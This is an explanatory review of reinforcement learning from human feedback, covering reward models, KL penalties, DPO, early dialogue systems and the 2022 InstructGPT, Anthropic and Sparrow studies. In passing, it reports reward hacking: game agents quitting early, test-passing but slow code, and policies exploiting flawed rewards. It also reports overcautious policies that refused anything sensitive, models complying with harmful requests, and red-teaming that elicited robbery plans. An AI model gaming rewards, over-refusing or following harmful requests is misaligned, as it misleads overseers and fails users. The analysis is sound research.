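# Training dialogue agents from human preferences: what has and has not been shown since 2022

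## How comparisons between replies become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and drawing one token after another. In RLHF, people compare replies to the same conversation, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to write more replies of the preferred kind. OpenAI announced in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have since used the method for their chat models. The method's parts are older than ChatGPT, and some come from work on video games and simulated robots.

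### One conversation and two replies

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Reply A opens with sympathy and suggests a single practice run and a choice of the one or two points that matter most. Reply B is brisker and tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it. Suppose a rater reads both and picks A. The dataset records this preference comparison as the user's message, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, usually without the rater's reason. The rater may have preferred A for its sympathy, its better advice or just its greater length, and only a large number of other comparisons can separate these reasons.

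Comparisons between replies carry little information, but developers train on them because nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a reply helps a nervous speaker, as one can easily check whether it stays under a hundred words. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, use humour as their example. A user may want a funny answer, but no one can list the criteria a computer should use to grade the joke. They describe the underlying problem as a mismatch of objectives, since developers first train a language model to match the statistics of a huge body of text, and users then want it to do particular jobs.

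Writing an approximate objective by hand is risky too. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, using any method that works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing agents that left a game early because they could lose points by staying.

Developers also have people write good replies and train the model to imitate them. This requires someone who can do the task well, and, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to do better than the demonstrator. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook's web edition, one core intuition behind training on comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. For example, a person who could not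 write a decent sonnet can often say which of two sonnets is worse.

This approach assumes that a function can represent what the user wants by giving each reply a number, and that a machine-learning model can approximate that function. Chaudhari and colleagues set out both assumptions, neither of which is obviously true.

### From a pretrained model to a reward model

Training begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token across a large body of text, but not specifically to answer questions. Lambert notes that such a model might follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because that extends the pattern.

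Developers usually correct this by supervised fine-tuning. They assemble conversations with good replies and train the model further to predict those replies token by token. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that they leave out the user's words so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose three-stage recipe (fine-tuning, reward model, reinforcement learning) became the standard one. A prompt can achieve part of the same effect without training. Developers place instructions or a few sample exchanges before the user's message, and the pretrained model continues in the same manner. Either method produces a model that answers, though imperfectly. From here on, this model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule that selects actions.

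The policy draws its tokens at random from a probability distribution, so it can produce several different replies to one prompt. Raters then choose among them, and the rating interface varies between projects. In Anthropic's early work, raters used an eight-step scale from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers trained only on which reply the rater preferred, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one.

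The developers then fit the reward model. They commonly take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number, r, for a whole reply to a given prompt. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

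The sigmoid turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving 50%. Predictions depend only on this difference, so adding five points to every reply's score changes none of them, and a score of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies.

For each comparison in the dataset, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

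loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1.0. Sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. The loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, if the rater did prefer A, and −log(0.27), or about 1.31, if the rater preferred B. Training then moves the two scores to make the observed choice more probable, with larger changes if the rater preferred B, by a ratio of 0.73 to 0.27. Developers repeat this for every comparison in the dataset, typically in a single pass, because further passes tend to fit the model to quirks of those particular comparisons.

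Under this formula, the score gap between two replies depends on how consistently raters agree, which need not match how much better one reply is. If ten raters see the same pair and seven choose A, the loss over those ten judgements is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. If nine choose A, the best gap is about 2.2. A trivial improvement that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger gap than an important one on which raters split. Meta's developers addressed part of this in Llama 2 by adding a margin to the loss based on how strongly raters said they preferred the chosen reply. Lambert says most reward models have no such addition.

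### Optimising the policy

The trained reward model can score replies that no rater has seen, and reinforcement learning uses it to do this on a large scale. The policy receives a prompt and writes a reply, which the reward model scores. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation in the early systems, then changes the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely and those of low-scoring replies less likely. The score applies to the whole reply and does not show how much each sentence contributed. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage.

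Developers do not simply maximise the score, however. The usual objective is

average of r(reply) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. In practice, developers estimate it from replies the policy generates, subtracting the starting model's log probability for each reply from the policy's. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a reply, the difference is about 2.3. With β set at 0.1, the penalty for that reply is 0.23, and the shift is a net gain only if it adds more reward than that.

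A case with only two possible replies shows how much β matters. Lambert shows that the policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Let A and B have the scores 1.2 and 0.2 as before, but suppose that the starting model wrote A only 1% of the time. If the developer sets β to 1, the best policy writes A about 2.7% of the time, but with β at 0.1 it writes A more than 99% of the time.

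The reward model learned from comparisons among replies that resembled the starting model's output, and the penalty keeps the policy near such text, where the scores have some basis. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that, with so little feedback to learn from, a reward model may give inaccurate scores to text unlike its training data. Strong optimisation will push the policy towards such text if it scores well. Lambert lists some of the results, including repeated passages, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads smoothly but ends in a badly wrong answer. The penalty does not make the reward model more accurate, nor does it remove the risk of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

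Even a well-restrained policy ends up writing differently from the model whose replies the raters compared. Developers therefore often collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's replies, fit a new reward model and train again. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2, and by 2026 developers of leading models were running many more rounds without publishing the details. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data supplier as six weeks of weekly batches for around $500,000, with much of the early data unusable. Partly because of the cost, many teams now have another language model make the comparisons. The training steps stay the same, but the reward model no longer learns directly from people's preferences.

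### Best-of-N, DPO and verifiable rewards

A reward model is useful even if nobody trains the policy on it. In best-of-N sampling, also called reranking, the policy writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change, but each use takes more computation because the system writes N replies for every one it delivers. Researchers often run best-of-N as a baseline because it shows how much a reward model can achieve by selection alone. In rejection sampling, a related method, developers also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring replies.

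Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. Its starting point is the formula for the best policy given above. If the best policy follows from the rewards, one can also run the algebra backwards and express the reward of a reply through the policy, as β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to write it. (A further term, the same for every reply to a given prompt, cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's.) Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

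loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

where π is the probability under the policy and π₀ the probability under the starting model. At the outset the two are equal, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the quantity inside the sigmoid becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to roughly 0.63. Developers can do all this with ordinary training code on a fixed file of comparisons, which is much of the reason that DPO spread so quickly in 2023 and 2024.

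DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected reply. Lambert reports that in practice both replies often become less probable, the rejected one more so. Some of the lost probability may then go to text that appears in neither. Standard DPO also doesn't sample new replies from the model during training, so it learns only from replies that existed when training began. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO, and adds that the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

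A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check and involves no preferences. If the policy is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise, however well it explained itself. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. Lambert gives the example of a short Fibonacci function that passes three tests and so earns the full reward. The function is very slow, but the tests do not measure speed. Because automatic checks are harder to exploit than a learned score, several teams training models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. The drawback is that some requests, such as the panicking speaker's, have no such check. Developers have generally kept preference training for these requests and used verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, combined the two signals in the last training stage of R1, its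 reasoning model of January 2025.

### Three results that all go by the name of improvement

When a developer reports that RLHF improved a policy, this may mean that the policy's replies now get higher scores from the reward model. If every new reply scores one point above the old reply to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would choose the new one 73% of the time. This prediction relies on the same reward model that the policy was trained to score well on, and it can be made without anyone reading the replies.

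It could instead mean a higher win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new policy's reply to another model's. A win rate records people's actual choices, so a reward-model score cannot replace it. But it depends on the opponent, since beating a weak model 70% of the time may not mean much, and on who does the judging. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who evaluate a policy may not be the people whose choices trained the reward model, and the two groups may want different things. In *Preference Data*, Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong. If two replies give different wrong dates for a treaty and raters pick the more clearly written one, the model that wrote it gets a higher win rate despite its wrong date.

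The third possible result is better performance by an independent measure, one that does not depend on which reply anyone liked, such as whether the answer matches a known solution, the program runs, or the user completes the task. In the presentation example, somebody would have to find out how the presentation went. A policy can raise its reward-model score and win more comparisons while its performance by an independent measure stays level or drops. A study that reports only one of the three results does not establish the other two.

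## What came before 2022, and whether the approach was new

The individual parts of RLHF were not new in 2022. Researchers had used human judgements as a training signal more than twenty years earlier, and by the end of 2021 they had also collected such judgements as comparisons, fitted reward models to them, applied the result to conversation and started from large pretrained language models. As far as the published record goes, nobody had yet combined all of these in an assistant meant to take any request.

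### Telephone systems around 2000

In the late 1990s, researchers at AT&T Labs built systems that held conversations over the telephone. A speech recogniser produced a likely transcript of the caller's words, and a dialogue manager chose what to do next. Developers had written the replies as templates, so the system only had to learn which template to use when. One of these systems, ELVIS, read people's email to them. It could prompt callers for one item at a time (first whether to select by sender or subject, then which sender), or let them say what they wanted in a single sentence. It also had three ways of summarising a folder and three of reading out several matching messages.

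*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011; first published in 2000) described how to choose dialogue strategies by reinforcement learning. Choosing the reward was difficult because Walker found task completion, user satisfaction and the effort a call takes each inadequate alone. A system that makes callers confirm everything demands more effort and annoys them, without necessarily completing more tasks. Satisfaction alone is not enough because a system can please callers without getting them their messages.

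Walker's solution was PARADISE, a method that she and three colleagues had proposed in 1997. It uses a collection of finished dialogues to estimate users' satisfaction as a weighted sum of task completion and factors such as the length of the call. That sum serves as the reward for a whole dialogue. Walker thus fitted a function to people's judgements and trained a system to score well on it, which is what a reward model is for. Her function used a few measurements of the call, whereas a present-day reward model takes the text itself as input. Larsen objected in 2003 that neither theory nor experiment supported the assumption that satisfaction is a weighted sum of such measurements.

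To collect training data, Walker had 73 people each carry out three email tasks with a version of ELVIS that made its choices at random. From the 219 dialogues she computed the value of every choice, working backwards from the reward at the end. Six new users then tried the resulting policy in 18 dialogues, and it did significantly better than the random version. The test was small and the random version was a weak baseline, but the experiment covered the full cycle of human judgement, fitted reward and reinforcement learning.

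Walker also helped develop NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011, first published in 2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues listed 42 situations in which the system had two options, such as whether to confirm the town it had just heard. This gives 2^42 possible policies, far too many to try one by one. They trained the system on 311 calls in which it had chosen at random. A call received a reward of 1 if the system queried its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's instructions, and −1 otherwise.

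This reward involves no human judgement. It would now be called a verifiable reward, so NJFun is a weaker precedent for RLHF than its place in the history suggests. It is more useful as an early test of whether a gain on one measure carries over to others, because callers also rated the call as good, so-so or bad and filled in a survey, and the researchers did not use these answers in training. With the learned policy, 64% of 124 test calls succeeded, against 52% of the training calls (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Two related measures computed from the logs improved significantly.

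The callers' opinions of the system did not improve. Their average verdict went from 0.18 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, and their willingness to use NJFun regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 on a five-point scale. Neither change was statistically significant, and with only 21 test subjects a moderate change could easily have gone undetected. Both very good and very bad opinions became rarer, and Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. Task completion rose from 46% to 69% on each person's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though that drop could be chance. The learned policy may have suited people who already knew the system.

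ELVIS and NJFun both learned in one batch after the calls were over. Gašić and colleagues (2013) later had a spoken dialogue system improve its policy while people were using it. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (Liu, Tür and colleagues, 2018), which cites that work, points out that such systems were tractable only if someone carefully designed the set of situations and actions in advance, and this confined them to narrow subjects.

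### Cobot and its volunteers

Cobot comes closer to a chatbot, because it had no task to complete. It was a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world whose users had been talking to one another since 1990. In 2001 Isbell, Shelton and colleagues described in *Cobot* how they trained it on those users' reactions. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as staying silent, bringing up a topic from the Boston Globe, introducing two people to each other, or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which everyone who agrees with a phrase repeats it. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugging or spanking it also counted, but with less weight.

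Cobot kept a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. The researchers did this partly to stop a few enthusiasts from dominating. In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, of whom 218 gave twenty or fewer. One person, User M, gave nearly a fifth of this feedback. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for that user came to choose them 99% of the time. Most other users gave so little feedback that the policies learned for them stayed close to random.

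The average reward fell over the five months, although reinforcement learning should make it rise. Isbell and colleagues argued that average reward was a misleading measure because people's tastes drift and people who are content stop giving rewards. They could show the second effect in the two most dedicated trainers, whose feedback declined even as Cobot matched their preferences. For everyone else, we can't tell from the logs whether silence meant contentment or boredom. The later method avoids this problem because its paid raters must choose between two replies, a practical advantage unrelated to its mathematics.

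### Ratings, and preferences computed from them

Researchers in Japan also worked on conversation without a task. In 2010 Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues built a "listening agent" from a large collection of dialogues in which one person listens to another. They used satisfaction ratings of the dialogues to learn which kind of move the agent should make next.

Ratings are hard to use as rewards because a step from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale may not mean as much as a step from 6 to 7, and one person's 5 may be another's 4. In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) used only the order of the ratings. If one dialogue was rated 6 and another 4, their algorithm looked for a reward function that put the first above the second, by any margin. They were adapting inverse reinforcement learning, which normally works out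 a reward function from examples of behaviour and treats all the examples as equally good, so it does not use ratings. Their version outperformed the algorithms then in common use for dialogue, and they suggested that it could stand in for human evaluators.

A reward function learned from pairwise preferences between dialogues existed a decade before ChatGPT. However, people had rated the dialogues one at a time rather than comparing them, and the researchers computed the preferences from those ratings. The learned reward guided the choice of the next move, not the wording of a reply.

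It was not obvious at the time that comparisons were a better form of human feedback than numerical ratings. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers on human feedback in language systems, 72 of which trained a model. It classed 22 of those 72, from 2014 to 2019, as predating the era of large pretrained models. Among these, work by Lawrence and colleagues in 2017 and 2018 found numerical ratings more useful than pairwise comparisons. Those were older models on narrower tasks, so the finding doesn't settle the question for chat assistants, but it is evidence against the idea that the field had long known comparisons were the right signal and only needed bigger models.

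The 22 papers also differ from the later work in their subjects, aims and use of feedback. Most concern translation or dialogue, with a few on topics such as financial recommendations and online shopping. According to Kirk and colleagues, they aimed to produce text that people would prefer, and none set out to align a system with human values. They mostly assumed that people share the same stable preferences. Few used direct human feedback, because it was slow and expensive to collect. Some used substitutes, such as the sentiment or length of a user's response. Others simulated feedback by measuring how close an output came to an existing human version, such as a published translation of a TED talk.

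The count of 22 does not include everything that existed. Kirk and colleagues searched for papers whose titles had at least two words from a list that included "human", "feedback" and "preferences", and then followed up references. ELVIS, NJFun, Cobot and the Japanese work all predate the period they covered.

### Neural dialogue systems, and a penalty for drifting

The 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, one of the 22, has "human teaching and feedback" in its title. Its system booked cinema tickets and, unlike NJFun, used a single neural network to get from the user's words to a choice of action, though templates still supplied the wording of its replies. The network first imitated example dialogues, then received corrections to the mistakes it made in its own conversations. Finally, it learned by reinforcement from a signal at the end of each dialogue that showed only whether the booking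 had succeeded, with a small deduction for every turn.

During training, a user simulator, a program that plays the customer, supplied both the corrections and the success signal. People were involved only at the end, when crowdworkers read 100 dialogues from each version and rated every system turn from 1 to 5. The version trained by imitation alone averaged 3.99, the one with corrections averaged 4.38, and the one that added reinforcement learning to both averaged 4.60. The rate of successful bookings, an automatic measure, rose along with the human ratings. But the customers in those dialogues were simulated, and the raters had not been trying to book anything.

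Two of the study's other results anticipate choices that developers made in 2022. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and started with reinforcement learning, the system still hardly ever succeeded after 10,000 simulated dialogues. The imitation-trained system identified everything the customer wanted in 85% of cases on a fixed test set, but in only 51% in live simulated conversation, where the customer used new phrasings and the system's earlier mistakes affected later turns. After corrections to 500 of its own dialogues, the figure rose to 67%. Developers later gave much the same reason for collecting fresh comparisons on each new policy's replies.

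By 2020 researchers were applying reinforcement learning to every word of an open-ended chat. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues from MIT and Google put more than forty neural chat models online for people to talk to. They then trained new policies on a fixed set of 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a model's response. Users could vote a response up or down, but the researchers mostly took the reward from the conversation itself, using signs such as positive sentiment or laughter in the user's next message.

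A policy that chooses among 20,000 tokens can earn reward in many strange ways. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded the system for asking questions and did not otherwise constrain it, it asked only questions, often meaningless ones, and made each as long as it could. To prevent this, they added a KL penalty for moving away from a pretrained language model, which makes their objective the same as RLHF's apart from a constant factor. They cite as precedents a 2017 paper led by Jaques, which used the same kind of penalty to fine-tune models that generate sequences, and a 2008 study by Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, which used supervised learning to keep a dialogue policy near its training data.

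The KL penalty helped, but the trained systems were still worse to talk to than the model they started from. Eighty crowdworkers chatted with the different versions and rated them on seven-point scales. For quality, the starting model averaged 2.65, the two policies trained with a KL penalty 2.23 and 1.98, and a policy trained without one 1.30. Across five such scales, the starting model totalled 16.0 points and the better penalised policy 12.2, a statistically significant difference. Users did laugh more and write more cheerfully to the penalised policies than to the starting model, as the training intended. The researchers suspected that the small dataset had made the policies' replies narrow and repetitive. They also conceded that their rewards probably did not cover what makes a conversation good.

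Jaques and colleagues also trained a policy with users' votes as the reward, but it received no more upvotes than policies trained on other signals. They concluded that voting was too much trouble for users and that the votes were too sparse to learn from, and they recommended implicit signals as more scalable. In 2022 the leading developers instead paid people for large numbers of explicit judgements.

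### From video games to GPT-3

OpenAI's method for InstructGPT descends from a different line of work, which began outside language. Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), showed people pairs of short video clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. This work had the complete central loop of RLHF, with people's choices replacing a hand-written reward and fresh comparisons collected as training went on.

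In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the loop to a pretrained language model, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue texts and to summarise them. Ziegler's raters chose among four outputs at a time, according to Kirk and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) concentrated on summarising Reddit posts. They started from versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and applied to this single task the same three-stage recipe later used for InstructGPT.

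Researchers had also used human preferences to train models as large as the biggest InstructGPT before 2022. Nakano and colleagues (2021) used demonstrations and comparisons to train models to answer questions with the help of web searches, and the largest of these was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic set out the broader aim of a general assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless, three words that several later projects adopted. They mostly relied on a prompt they had written, full of examples of good behaviour, and then trained a model to behave as if the prompt were always present. They also studied preference models and found that votes on sites such as Reddit were a readily available source of early training data for them. They did not train the assistant by reinforcement learning, a step Anthropic reported in 2022, starting from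 the same 52-billion-parameter model.

Google used a different method for LaMDA, a large pretrained model built for conversation, which Thoppilan and colleagues described in January 2022. Crowdworkers answered questions about one reply at a time, such as whether it was sensible, interesting or safe, instead of choosing between replies. Google then fine-tuned the model on these labels by supervised learning, so that it could score its own candidate replies, discard the unsafe ones and send the best of the rest. LaMDA complicates the claim that RLHF made large models conversational, because Google trained it on human feedback without using comparisons or reinforcement learning.

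### What 2022 added

For each component, the table lists the earliest example discussed here and the form the component took in the three main training studies of 2022, which produced InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow.

| Component | Existed by | Early form | Form in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements as a training signal | 2000, Walker; 2001, Isbell and colleagues | Choice among ready-made actions | Every token of a free reply |
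| Reward fitted to judgements | 2000, Walker | Weighted sum of a few measurements of a call | Language model that reads the whole conversation |
| Pairwise preferences | 2012, Sugiyama and colleagues; 2017, Christiano and colleagues | Computed from ratings; then direct choices between video clips | Direct choices between replies |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | 2017 for sequences; 2020 for chat, Jaques and colleagues | KL penalty with rewards from sentiment and laughter | KL penalty with a reward model |
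| Preference training of a large pretrained model | 2019, Ziegler and colleagues; 2021, Nakano and colleagues | One or two tasks per model | Open-ended requests |
| All of these in a general assistant | No published example before 2022 | None | The three studies named above |

Judging by the first five rows, those who call the approach old are right about the method. InstructGPT's training method added little to the one Stiennon and colleagues had used, and ELVIS was already trained to optimise a reward fitted to users' opinions. Kirk and colleagues say they included the older papers to give this work due credit, and accounts of RLHF that begin with ChatGPT do leave it out.

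The last two rows support the opposite reading. Every earlier system had a narrow job, a short menu of actions, or both, and the results were poor where the conversation was open-ended. InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed. It also drew on many more judgements. Cobot received 3,171 signals in five months, while OpenAI's raters ranked up to nine replies per prompt, or as many as 36 pairwise comparisons, for tens of thousands of prompts. Cobot and the MIT study had already collected feedback interactively, but their users reacted only when they felt like it. For Anthropic's assistant and for Sparrow, raters talked with the model and chose between its replies as they went along, so the comparisons covered the kinds of exchange a deployed assistant would meet.

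The result in 2022 was therefore more novel than the technique. Earlier studies gave little reason to expect it, since NJFun's callers were no happier with the version that completed more tasks, and the MIT policies drew more laughter while their ratings fell. None of those studies shows which change produced the 2022 result, because the starting model, the amount of feedback and the kind of feedback had all changed by then.

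## The three 2022 training studies and what their raters preferred

In 2022, three companies published studies of general assistants trained on comparisons between replies. OpenAI presented InstructGPT in March in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic presented its assistant in April in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind presented Sparrow in September in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022).

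Each study compared several versions of one pretrained model that differed only in what was done after pretraining, so readers can ask how much the human feedback added.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest starting model | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Anthropic's own, 52 billion | DeepMind's Chinchilla, 70 billion |
| Raters | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test | US crowdworkers, plus some freelancers | UK native English speakers with a degree |
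| Human data | Written answers to 13,000 prompts; rankings of replies to 33,000 | 118,000 helpfulness comparisons; 44,000 on harmful requests | 73,000 comparisons; 14,576 conversations meant to break a rule |
| Main baselines | GPT-3 with and without a prompt of examples; fine-tuned GPT-3 | The same model, trained to act as if it had a prompt of good examples | Chinchilla with a prompt, with and without web search |
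| Agreement on the better reply | 73% between labellers | 63% between researchers and crowdworkers | 67% between raters choosing among three replies |

The agreement figures are not quite comparable. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time with two replies but only 33% with three, and Anthropic's figure measures agreement between its crowdworkers and its own researchers on about 320 examples. But in all three studies, two people disagreed about the better reply at least a quarter of the time. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of a reply's quality, and the win rates below are informative only because they average over many comparisons.

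### InstructGPT

OpenAI screened its labellers for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, skill at spotting harmful text, and agreement with the researchers on a practice task. The researchers then wrote detailed instructions and answered the labellers' questions in a shared chat room. Customers had typed most of the prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. Nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and over 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and tested the models on prompts from customers who did not appear in the training data.

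The training followed the three stages already described. OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them because training the largest reward model could be unstable. It also mixed some pretraining into the reinforcement learning stage to limit performance losses on public benchmarks.

Labellers liked the models trained by reinforcement learning best, followed by the fine-tuned model, GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples, and plain GPT-3. To find a good prompt for GPT-3, two OpenAI researchers spent an hour each looking for one, and OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose between their entries. At the largest size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's reply to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points) and to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time (±4 points).

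Neither figure shows what the comparisons themselves contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned from the 13,000 written answers. The relevant figure is its win rate against the fine-tuned model, which was about 73%. This is a large gain from the preference stages, although the test did not hold the amount of training constant. Fine-tuning the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, while the reinforcement learning took 60 and used tens of thousands of additional prompts. (Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640.) InstructGPT also did no worse against the fine-tuned model than against prompted GPT-3, which is a little odd because prompted GPT-3 was the weaker of the two. But the difference is within the margins of error, and a gap of a few points between separate evaluations is weak evidence.

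Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether any large collection of instructions would have worked as well. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which recast standard language tasks as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Question answering and classification are common in public collections because a program can grade them, but they made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

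InstructGPT beat GPT-3 at all three sizes. In the most often quoted comparison, labellers preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had its prompt of examples. This does not show that the small model knew more. In one example, which the researchers picked to illustrate the difference at the largest size, the prompt is a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. A labeller choosing between an answer and a list of further requests will usually take the answer, even if the other model could have done well with a better prompt.

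Customers had written these prompts for a model that follows instructions, which could have favoured InstructGPT, so OpenAI repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

Labellers also answered narrower questions about each reply, and these judgements are closer to an independent measure. In tasks where the reply should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, they found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's replies and 41% of GPT-3's. They also found that InstructGPT more often kept to explicit limits, such as two paragraphs or fewer, and less often missed the point of the instruction altogether.

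These results could reflect the tastes of forty people whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with its researchers. To test this, the company hired a second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The preference for InstructGPT therefore wasn't limited to the people who trained it. But both sets of labellers were contractors for the same company, and Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

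The labellers were also judging replies to other people's requests, so they had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. Most comparisons were judged by only one labeller because of the cost. OpenAI's instructions to labellers could also affect how the model answered. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, then listed possible factors before saying that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

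During training, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which it said was what it really cared about. The resulting model usually did as users asked, even when the request was harmful, and when instructed to write toxic text it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The study did not measure how much changing this would reduce the model's helpfulness.

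### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked the model for help with anything that could be done in text, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the red-teaming task, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and at each turn chose the more harmful reply. In both tasks, the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

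Anthropic was less strict about its raters than OpenAI. It chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, reasoning that people who hold interesting conversations also have good judgement, and it largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. About twenty people produced about 80% of the early data. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred replies with broken web links, which, as Bai and colleagues point out, must be among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

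The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to harm would be right about half the time, so one that is right much less often has learned something that leads it to the wrong choice. In the helpfulness data, a full answer usually beats a refusal. A reward model trained only on that data will therefore tend to score a detailed plan for a robbery above a polite refusal, which is an error when judged by the raters' choices. A reward model trained only on the red-teaming data is likely to make the opposite error and score a refusal above a good answer about tax returns. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two did much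 better, and the larger ones could handle both kinds of request without much sensitivity to the proportions.

The policies showed the same conflict. Those that Anthropic trained only for helpfulness were far easier to lead into harmful replies than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But earlier in the project, many policies trained for both gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that these policies had been optimised too far for harmlessness and not far enough for helpfulness. "I can't answer that" scores well on nearly every harmful request and is easy to learn, whereas a helpful reply has to be different each time.

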